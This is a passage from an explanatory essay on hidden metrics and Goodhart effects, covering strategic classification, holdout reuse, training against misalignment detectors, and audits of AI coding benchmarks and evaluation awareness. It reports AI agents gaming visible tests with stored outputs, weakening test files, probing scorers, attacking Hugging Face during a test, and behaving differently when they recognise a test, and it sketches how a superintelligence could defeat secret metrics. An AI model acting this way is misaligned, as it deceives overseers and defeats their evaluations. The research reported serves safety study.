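A judge can also reveal only some information about the rule, as an employer does by telling candidates which topics an interview will cover. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving applicants shared beliefs about which rule the judge might be using. The judge then announces a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. Applicants drop the rules outside the set and choose the change that maximises their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

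The formula for evenly spread beliefs applies to the pass-mark example. Suppose the judge uses a mark of 55, and applicants think any mark from 45 to 65 is equally likely.

| What the judge announces | How applicants respond | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody climbs | Refuses the qualified applicants between 50 and 55 |
| The mark is 55 | Everyone between 45 and 55 climbs to 55 | Accepts the unqualified applicants between 45 and 50 |
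| The mark is between 54 and 60 | Everyone between 50 and 60 climbs to 60 | None |

Without an announcement, each extra point raises an applicant's chance of passing by only one twentieth but takes effort worth a tenth of the value of acceptance, so nobody tries to raise their score. An announced range of 54 to 60 is narrow enough to make the effort worthwhile, but only for applicants who start above 50. Those who raise their scores go all the way to 60 to be certain of passing.

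The judge could get the same result by using and publishing a pass mark of 60. Partial release helps here because the judge has to keep a mark that is too low, and a vague announcement makes applicants behave as if it were higher.

In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the judge does best by telling applicants nothing new. Scores run from 0 to 2, applicants are qualified from 1.9 upwards, and the judge requires a 2. Accuracy is 55% if the judge publishes the pass mark and 100% if not, because applicants are already 90% sure that it is 1.8. Unqualified applicants raise their scores to 1.8 and fail. Only qualified applicants are close enough to 2 to find the extra effort worthwhile for a 10% chance that it is needed. A judge could not count on applicants having such a helpful false belief.

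Even a judge who knows what applicants believe may struggle to choose which set of possible rules to announce. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, though they give efficient methods for evenly spread ones. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) has the judge learn the rule and the announced set together. Applicants know that one rule in the set will apply, but not which one, so exam candidates who have mastered only one topic cannot know whether they will pass.

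### Random rules and changing rules

A judge who picks a rule at random can draw it before or after applicants respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares the two timings when an adversary chooses a long sequence of applicants to cause as many mistakes as possible. When choosing each applicant, the adversary knows the probability of each rule but not which one is drawn.

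An example with certificates illustrates the main idea of their proofs. Suppose a qualified applicant has time to earn any one of ten certificates, and the judge will accept only one, chosen at random. If the judge announces the choice first, the applicant earns the right certificate and gets in. If the judge chooses after the applicant has earned a certificate, the applicant has only a one in ten chance. An unqualified applicant who already holds one certificate and cannot earn another has a one in ten chance either way. Keeping the choice secret therefore keeps out qualified applicants without keeping out any more unqualified ones.

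Ahmadi and colleagues give algorithms for a judge who draws a rule at random and shows it to applicants before they respond. Compared with the best fixed rule, the extra mistakes per applicant shrink towards zero as the number of applicants grows. If the judge draws the rule after applicants respond, an adversary can force many times more mistakes than the best fixed rule makes, and the multiple grows with the number of ways an applicant can change their features.

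This result differs from the employer's case, where the coin toss had to stay secret until the work was done, again because V is different. The employer wants the worker to spread effort over both tasks, but the admissions judge gains nothing when an applicant prepares for the wrong certificate.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a judge who keeps improving the rule and hides the current version. Applicants know the past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, as students might use previous years' admission cutoffs. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. Hiding the current rule can multiply the judge's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) compared with publishing it, which is a factor of 10 when γ is 0.9.

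The extra mistakes arise because applicants keep preparing for the old rule after the judge has found a better one. Suppose the old rule has been in force for a long time and qualified applicants can prepare for only one of the two rules. The new rule outweighs the old one only after seven rounds if γ is 0.9, and only after 69 if γ is 0.99. In each of those rounds, the judge may refuse a qualified applicant who prepared for the old rule. If the judge had published the new rule, applicants would have switched immediately.

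Secrecy also makes it harder for the judge to learn from mistakes. Applicants who know they can't pass a published rule leave their features alone, so if the judge wrongly refuses one of them, it can see that person's true features. Under a hidden rule, the same applicant may make a pointless change, and the judge can no longer tell which of several kinds of applicant they were. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of mistakes by the number of kinds that can look the same after such changes.

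These are worst-case results for a judge who chooses rules without randomness, when some rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it. They show that hiding a changing rule can lead to many more mistakes, but not that it usually does.

### Who pays for secrecy

Hiding the rule harms qualified applicants most directly. In the pass-mark setting, where the judge's mark is at least as high as the true standard, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the rule gives the lowest possible rate of wrongful refusals. Revealing nothing never produces more wrongful acceptances than publishing everything. A lender who loses far more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer could therefore prefer secrecy, even when it makes the lender's decisions less accurate overall.

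The burden also depends on whom applicants know. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to simulate borrowers who learned from the decisions made about their friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have been approved if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she misjudged the rule so badly that her changes led to a refusal. Another was approved after making changes she didn't need. A third could have qualified easily but had few contacts, wrongly concluded that approval was out of reach, and did not try.

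Secrecy may therefore give the least protection against the people it is meant to stop. A business that coaches applicants can collect the decisions that thousands of its clients received and estimate the rule well, while an honest applicant with few contacts has to guess. Publishing the rule removes this advantage, although qualified applicants may still have to work to clear a higher bar.

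## How much secrecy does a hidden test lose each time it is used?

A coaching business learns a hidden rule from its clients' results, and someone who can take the same hidden test many times can learn from their own, without ever seeing a question. This matters in machine learning, where developers train a model on one set of examples and measure it on a held-out test, a second set kept out of training. In a prediction competition, V is a model's accuracy on all future cases, and U is its accuracy on the n cases in the hidden test. The first time a developer uses the test, U is a fair estimate of V. If the developer changes the model in response to the score and tries again, the new model depends partly on the test items.

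Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin tosses, so no way of answering is better than guessing. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, and the luckiest scores about 51.6%. The contestant then discards every list that scored below 50% and submits a new one that answers each question the way most of the remaining 500 or so lists did. Those lists average only about 50.4%, but the majority vote combines their small advantages and scores about 57%, although it would still get only 50% on new questions.

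Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this the boosting attack and prove that rounding the scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is one percentage point here, does not prevent it.

### What each answer gives away

If a contestant fixes all k attempts in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the scores can be:

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

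The error grows roughly as √(log k / n). For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, that is about 0.026 with constants omitted. If each attempt can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n), which is about 0.32 for the same numbers. (The constant for the majority vote is about 0.22, which is why it gained 7 points and not 32.)

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to draw valid conclusions when each analysis depends on earlier results from the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to count what a test has leaked. If b bits are enough to write down everything a developer has learned from the test, there are at most 2^b possible histories, and so at most 2^b models the developer might try next. The chance of a misleading score is therefore at most 2^b times what it would be for a single model fixed in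 advance. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, this limits the error in the score to roughly √(0.35b/n), where n is the number of test examples.

An exact score on 10,000 items takes about 13 bits to write down, and a pass-or-fail answer takes one. The limit on the error is about 0.19 after 1,000 pass-or-fail answers, but about 0.68 after 1,000 exact scores, which guarantees almost nothing.

A developer can overfit a hidden test, meaning fit the quirks of its particular items, without intending to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 random-noise variables. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined them into a classifier. Because the held-out examples had helped select the variables,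 the classifier scored over 63% on them, although its true accuracy was 50%.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out data.

1. The developer asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with some random noise added, the program reports the training figure. The developer could already calculate that figure, so they learn only that it holds up.
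4. If the figures differ by more, the program reports the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. The noise makes the answers depend so little on any one test item that a developer cannot fit a model to the items. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a different method for confirming scientific hypotheses before publication, criticises this cap on "bad" hypotheses.

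For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.05, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 70 million test items. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's values are not meant for direct use, and they chose smaller ones in their experiment. With only 10,000 held-out examples, Thresholdout still stopped the analyst from overfitting to noise. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the variables carried information.

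### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is for competitions with a public leaderboard, where contestants mainly need to know their best score so far. The Ladder handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's score on the hidden test.
2. If the score beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step η, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
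3. Otherwise, it publishes the previous best again.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a contestant can set only about 1/η records. The timing and value of each record are enough to reconstruct everything the contestant has learned. With a step η of 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, storing them takes at most about 183 bits, compared with about 13,000 for exact scores. A smaller step makes the scores more precise but leaks more information. With the best choice of step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant uses the scores.

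| Attempts k, with n = 10,000 | Limit if fixed in advance | Possible error with adaptive attempts and exact scores | Limit with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.12 |

These figures omit constants, so the trend down each column is more informative than the exact values. The Ladder's advantage appears when there are many attempts.

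The Ladder makes the boosting attack much weaker because very few random submissions set a record. Out of 1,000, only about seven would set one even without a minimum step, so the contestant has about seven useful lists to combine instead of 500. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a test with 4,000 hidden labels. It inflated scores badly under the ordinary system of Kaggle, the largest host of such competitions, but only slightly under a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically.

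They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, so contestants lost little useful information. But it requires each contestant to have only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a contestant with ten accounts makes the necessary test ten times as large.

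### Why Kaggle contestants rarely overfit

Hidden tests have lasted much better in practice than the worst case suggests. Kaggle splits each hidden test in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, stay secret until the end. If contestants overfit the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

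*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of substantial overfitting. In one competition with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test items, √(k/n) is 0.64, but even among the top tenth of submissions the public scores were only about one percentage point too high. Another had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items, and its top submissions did slightly better on the private part.

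Of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had large gaps. One had split its data unevenly between the two parts. The other four had very small tests, including one with 90 public items and one whose roughly 4,000 items came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

Several things probably kept overfitting low:

- Blum and Hardt point out that contestants who check only whether a new model clearly beats their last best are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves.
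- Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that models built for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet make very similar predictions. A thousand similar models give the search fewer chances to fit the test than a thousand unrelated ones.
- Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and the total number of submissions is spread over many teams.
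- A contestant gains little from inflating a public score, because the private score decides the prize.

For the last reason, the Kaggle result is weak evidence about adversaries. It shows that people trying to build good predictors seldom exhaust a large hidden test by accident, but someone who benefits from a high public score could still use the boosting attack.

Comparing two halves of the same test cannot reveal a flaw that both halves share. If a test rewards answers that merely sound honest, a thousand new questions of the same kind will reward them too. The theorems limit how far a score on the hidden items can stray from the score on all items of that kind. For AI alignment, the main worry is usually the gap between that overall score and V, which the theorems do not limit.

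### Training against a detector, or rejecting with it

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Suppose a developer has a detector that often recognises misaligned models. The developer could include the detector's verdict in the score used for training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) in many small steps, each chosen to improve that score, so every step would push the model towards getting past the detector. Alternatively, the developer could use the detector only to accept or reject finished models, which is called validation.

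MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that the difference is one of kind as well as degree. In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and a random idea produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It is easy to fool, because every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a model that passes.

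If the developer trains against this detector, MacDermott expects misaligned models to become undetectable but stay misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another random idea, 18 out of 100 models pass, of which 9 are aligned. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

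MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence on the spot works well, but if you announce the test on a poster, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

He acknowledges that real validation is messier, since developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. The benefit also depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. Several detectors would help if their mistakes were independent. In the original example, passing two such detectors would raise the chance from 10% to 90%.

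A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects any general rule for or against training on such a measure. Its argument uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

Training on a measure usually makes the last ratio worse, but it may also make more models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the detector useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from validation. If it raised the share to only 30%, validation would be better. The reply suggests that training on a measure may help most early on, before a model is able to fake the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post, also argues that training against stand-ins for good behaviour can help produce it.

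The reply adds that discarding models is expensive. If a training run costs $10 billion, a developer may be able to reject only a few models before giving in and accepting one that fails. The reply recommends using a good detector on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, instead of trying ideas at random until a model passes.

### How many rejections can a validation test survive?

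Suppose every idea on the list fails and produces a misaligned model. If each model independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one will probably have passed after seven models. With a 1% chance it takes 69 models, and with a 0.1% chance it takes 693.

In MacDermott's example, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many models failed before it, because the ideas are independent and the developer learns nothing from a rejection. The table compares this with two other cases.

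| Models rejected before the first pass | Independent ideas | Ideas tend to fail together | Developer adapts after each rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| 8 | 50% | 24% | 10% |

Both the longer reply and a commenter on MacDermott's post objected that ideas from the same research community probably succeed or fail together. To reflect this, the third column assumes a 50% chance that none of the ideas ever works and a 50% chance that each produces an aligned model 20% of the time. The average is still 10%, but each rejection makes it likelier that none of them works. After 14 rejections, a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

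The last column assumes that after each rejection, the developer changes the training in a way that raises a misaligned model's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, without making any more models aligned. After eight rejections, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment.

Most developers in that position would accept a model long before the eighth rejection. On average they would reject about two models, compared with four to five when the ideas are independent. The accepted model would be aligned only 28% of the time, though the falling number of rejections would look like progress. The 10-point rise is an invented figure, and the real one would depend on how much the developer learns from each failure and how they respond.

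A hidden test loses secrecy more slowly if developers don't learn the details of each failure. A developer who is told only "rejected" or "accepted", and who stops at the first "accepted", could have written down the whole sequence of models in advance, because each new attempt can only follow an unbroken run of rejections. Dwork and colleagues' other method, SparseValidate, is based on similar reasoning. It answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out data but limits how often it gives the rarer answer. A developer who learns the score or sees which items the model failed can use that information to target the next attempt. But even a bare rejection can lead a developer to add training that makes models look better on any test of that kind, and counting the bits of information the test reveals does not measure that effect.

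### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

For this reason, OpenAI avoids training models on measures of their chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. During reinforcement learning, automated graders score the model's work, and the scores help set its reward. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that if the reward depends on the chain of thought, the model may learn to write misleading reasoning.

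On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for this stage of training, which The Indian Express described in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but developers should adjust the graders to penalise models that try to exploit or hack their test environments. OpenAI therefore trains against cheating visible in a model's actions and uses its reasoning only for monitoring.

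The separation is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Even perfect separation would not remove all the pressure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates both during training and before deployment how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour, and a model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage. If developers respond to poor results by changing the training and trying again, they select models by that measure, though far more slowly than if it were part of the reward.

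## How well do hidden tests work on today's AI systems?

Many programmers now hand whole projects to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision. Agents can write more code than anyone will read, so developers often rely on automated tests. Here V is software that does what the developer asked for, and U is the share of tests it passes. The agent can usually see the tests and run them as often as it likes, so U is hardly secret.

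*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible tests of this kind with hidden ones. Agents were given 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, check the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test may ask for all three in one query.

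The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and for every task Zhao and colleagues have a reference program that passes both sets of tests. The hidden tests therefore require nothing that the agent could not have known about.

### What the hidden tests caught

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones across three search methods: revising one version of the program repeatedly, doing the same but returning the version with the best visible score, and exploring a branching tree of versions. For two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, the gap depended more on the search method, but no method was best for both.

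In the clearest case of gaming, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler first, but later in the same run it produced a 2,900-line table that stored the correct output for each visible test.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored outputs, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

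The search method chose versions by their visible score, so it dropped the real compiler and kept the table. Without the hidden tests, a developer who did not read the code would have seen only an improvement from 53% to 97%.

Larger projects had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

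More searching did not close the gap either, and the worst cases often became worse. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself, but not how fast it made the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure but not the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100.

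### Is the gap always gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits like the stored table were rare. More often, an agent wrote code that handled each feature separately and broke when a user combined them. Because of this, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this kind of failure as deliberate, and an honest programmer of limited skill could have made the same mistake.

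Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the gaps come from lack of skill. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Showing an agent more of what the developer wants seems to help if the agent could already do it but had no reason to try.

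The gap is therefore better evidence that a visible score is too high than evidence of the agent's intent. A developer deciding whether to use the software may not care about that intent, but the remedy depends on it. Hiding tests gives an agent less to game but doesn't make it any better at building databases.

Hidden tests can also find faults that nobody was exploiting. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler that passed a widely used public collection of over 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The hidden tests caught this fault because they checked whether the compiler rejected invalid programs, which the public collection had never tested.

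### When the answers are already public

Test authors often save work by collecting problems from public sources. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the standard measures of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The grading tests stay hidden during the attempt, but the original fix is on the public web, where AI developers gather training data.

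OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of how much of the benchmark models remembered. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some problems, so each had seen at least some of the benchmark in training.

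OpenAI also asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description did not specify, such as the name of a function, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 flawed problems alone are about 16% of all 500.

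The two faults make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the description, even a capable model will usually fail unless it has memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software.

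OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit established that the models had seen some of the answers and were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but not how many points they gained from memory.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some hidden tests again enforced requirements that a model could not reasonably infer, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass.

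A task with unstated requirements fails Manheim's condition that people must understand the goal without seeing the metric. This is unfair to honest solvers and favours any system that has found out about the test some other way.

### Keeping a test private

For benchmarks published online, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find test files and remove them from training data. Both measures depend on developers wanting to keep the test out. Having experts write new problems and never publishing them is more secure but expensive, especially if people also grade the answers.

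A model with web access can find leaked answers to a private test while taking it. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts online, and some web pages contain the benchmark's answers. After improving its leak detection, Anthropic found 11 such cases in Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent run. It blacklisted the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the agents still solved eight. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, so these leaks had little effect on the score, though a blacklist covers only the leaks that somebody has noticed.

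### Hiding the fact that it is a test

Hiding the questions and the scoring rule conceals what a test measures, but the model may still know that it is being tested. Similarly, if Lazear's drivers could spot a hidden police car from far enough away, they would slow down for it and speed everywhere else, even if they didn't know how the police set fines.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has the same effect. A model that recognises a safety test can avoid anything a judge might object to until the test ends, even if it doesn't know which behaviour the judge is scoring.

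Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and none of those it classifies as tests. Suppose also that it misclassifies tests as often as it misclassifies real tasks.

| Cases the model classifies correctly | Cheating in tests | Cheating in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 5% |
| 76% | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| 89% | 1.1% | 8.9% |

At 89%, the model cheats about eight times as often in real use as in the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would estimate the test rate more precisely but would not close this gap.

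A model that recognises a simulation may instead behave worse than usual, because nothing it does there has consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

### How well can models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. The model's score for that record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

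The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in that family. The last two rows of the table above use these AUROC figures. For a model that gives a single yes-or-no verdict and misjudges tests and real use at the same rate, AUROC equals the share of correct verdicts.

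These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model could hide its ability by giving wrong answers.

The answers also depended heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the records from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but over 89% of the same records when asked where the conversation came from. Every model tested on this point rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the AI system in the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Models that seem to recognise a test may therefore be partly responding to writing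 style.

### What models notice without being asked

Developers look for unprompted awareness of being tested in the model's written reasoning, which may include a remark that the situation looks like a test. They also look in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while working, where researchers can sometimes find a pattern associated with suspecting a test.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from both. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and the tests it went through.) The internal activity suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The breakdown by individual turns was:

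| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal activity only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Somebody reading only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns. They would have missed the 6.5% in which it appeared only internally, which is about six out of every seven turns with a clear sign. The internal method also makes mistakes, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

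Anthropic's later system cards suggest that the problem persists. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its work would be graded, which seemed to affect its behaviour modestly. In June, it described evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". At the end of that month, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to express awareness of being tested.

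The trend in models' awareness of being tested is hard to measure because different methods give conflicting results. The AI commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 expressed this awareness more often than its recent predecessors on one measure, but less often on Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong.

Researchers can test more directly whether a model's awareness of being tested matters by suppressing that awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other results changed little, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

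This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. The model would then make the same check in real use, and suppressing it would make the model behave less safely than it normally does. The suppression also affected the model's written remarks about being tested more than its internal recognition of the test, so it may have removed only part of the awareness.

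### When an agent does not know how it will be scored

An agent whose success depends on a hidden test has a reason to find out what the test checks. Some agents try to work this out by reasoning alone, as GPT-5.2 did when it predicted what the hidden tests would check in the SWE-bench problem with the unmentioned parameter. This is harmless as long as the guess leads to work that the developer wants.

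Other agents try to reach the test itself. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research by rewarding it for passing hidden tests. They found suspicious actions, such as looking through a project's history or editing test files, in 21.3% of its runs, but most turned out to be innocent. A panel of three AI judges confirmed attempts to cheat at a rate of 2.5%, and the rate stayed at or below 3% throughout training while the share of problems solved rose from 49.1% to 61.5%.

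None of the confirmed attempts worked. In most of them the agent tried to weaken a test that would grade its work, and the system restored the original tests before grading. That protection would have worked on visible tests too, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping tests out of an agent's control than for hiding them. The result also comes from a small model, and larger ones may be more resourceful.

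The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the test's scorer, which they had a mistaken belief about, rather than to steal the answers.

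Two of the three investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research. They inferred the agents' motives largely from written reasoning and used AI systems to analyse far more material than they could read, so they expect some errors remain. Most of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is hard to say how typical the behaviour was.

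Publishing the scoring rule would have removed the agents' need to investigate the scorer, but it would also have told them that simpler cheating would succeed. They wrongly believed that the scorer would run a particular check for cheating. This belief discouraged the simpler cheating, but it also gave them a reason to look for something more elaborate. A developer could do better by adding the check and announcing it, if the check is good enough to work even when agents know about it.

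The test had another flaw, which secrecy did not cause. Perhaps 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. An agent can pass an impossible task only by gaming the scorer. The broken tasks in the two SWE-bench audits create a similar but milder incentive to cheat, which a developer can remove by checking that every task has a fair solution.

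On SpecBench, by contrast, the agents worked towards the visible tests, and the hidden score did not affect whether they succeeded. They had little reason to look for it, so the hidden tests exposed the stored table of outputs without becoming a target. A developer can do the same by using a hidden test only to audit finished work. This becomes harder once the results influence training, because each use leaks information about the test and because a model trained on those results can benefit from understanding it.

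## Why is secrecy expected to fail against a superintelligent adversary?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gave no argument for his claim that secrecy is unlikely to scale, but the case for it is fairly easy to reconstruct. A hidden metric protects V only if the adversary needs to know U and cannot learn it. A superintelligent adversary might get around this in any of these ways:

- *Inferring the metric:* it works out U from what it knows about the people who chose it.
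- *Finding the metric out:* it steals the information, or tricks somebody into revealing it.
- *Doing without the metric:* it satisfies every measure its judges might plausibly be using, until they can no longer stop it.

The adversary needs only one of these to work, so a judge who relies on secrecy has to block them all.

### Inferring or stealing the metric

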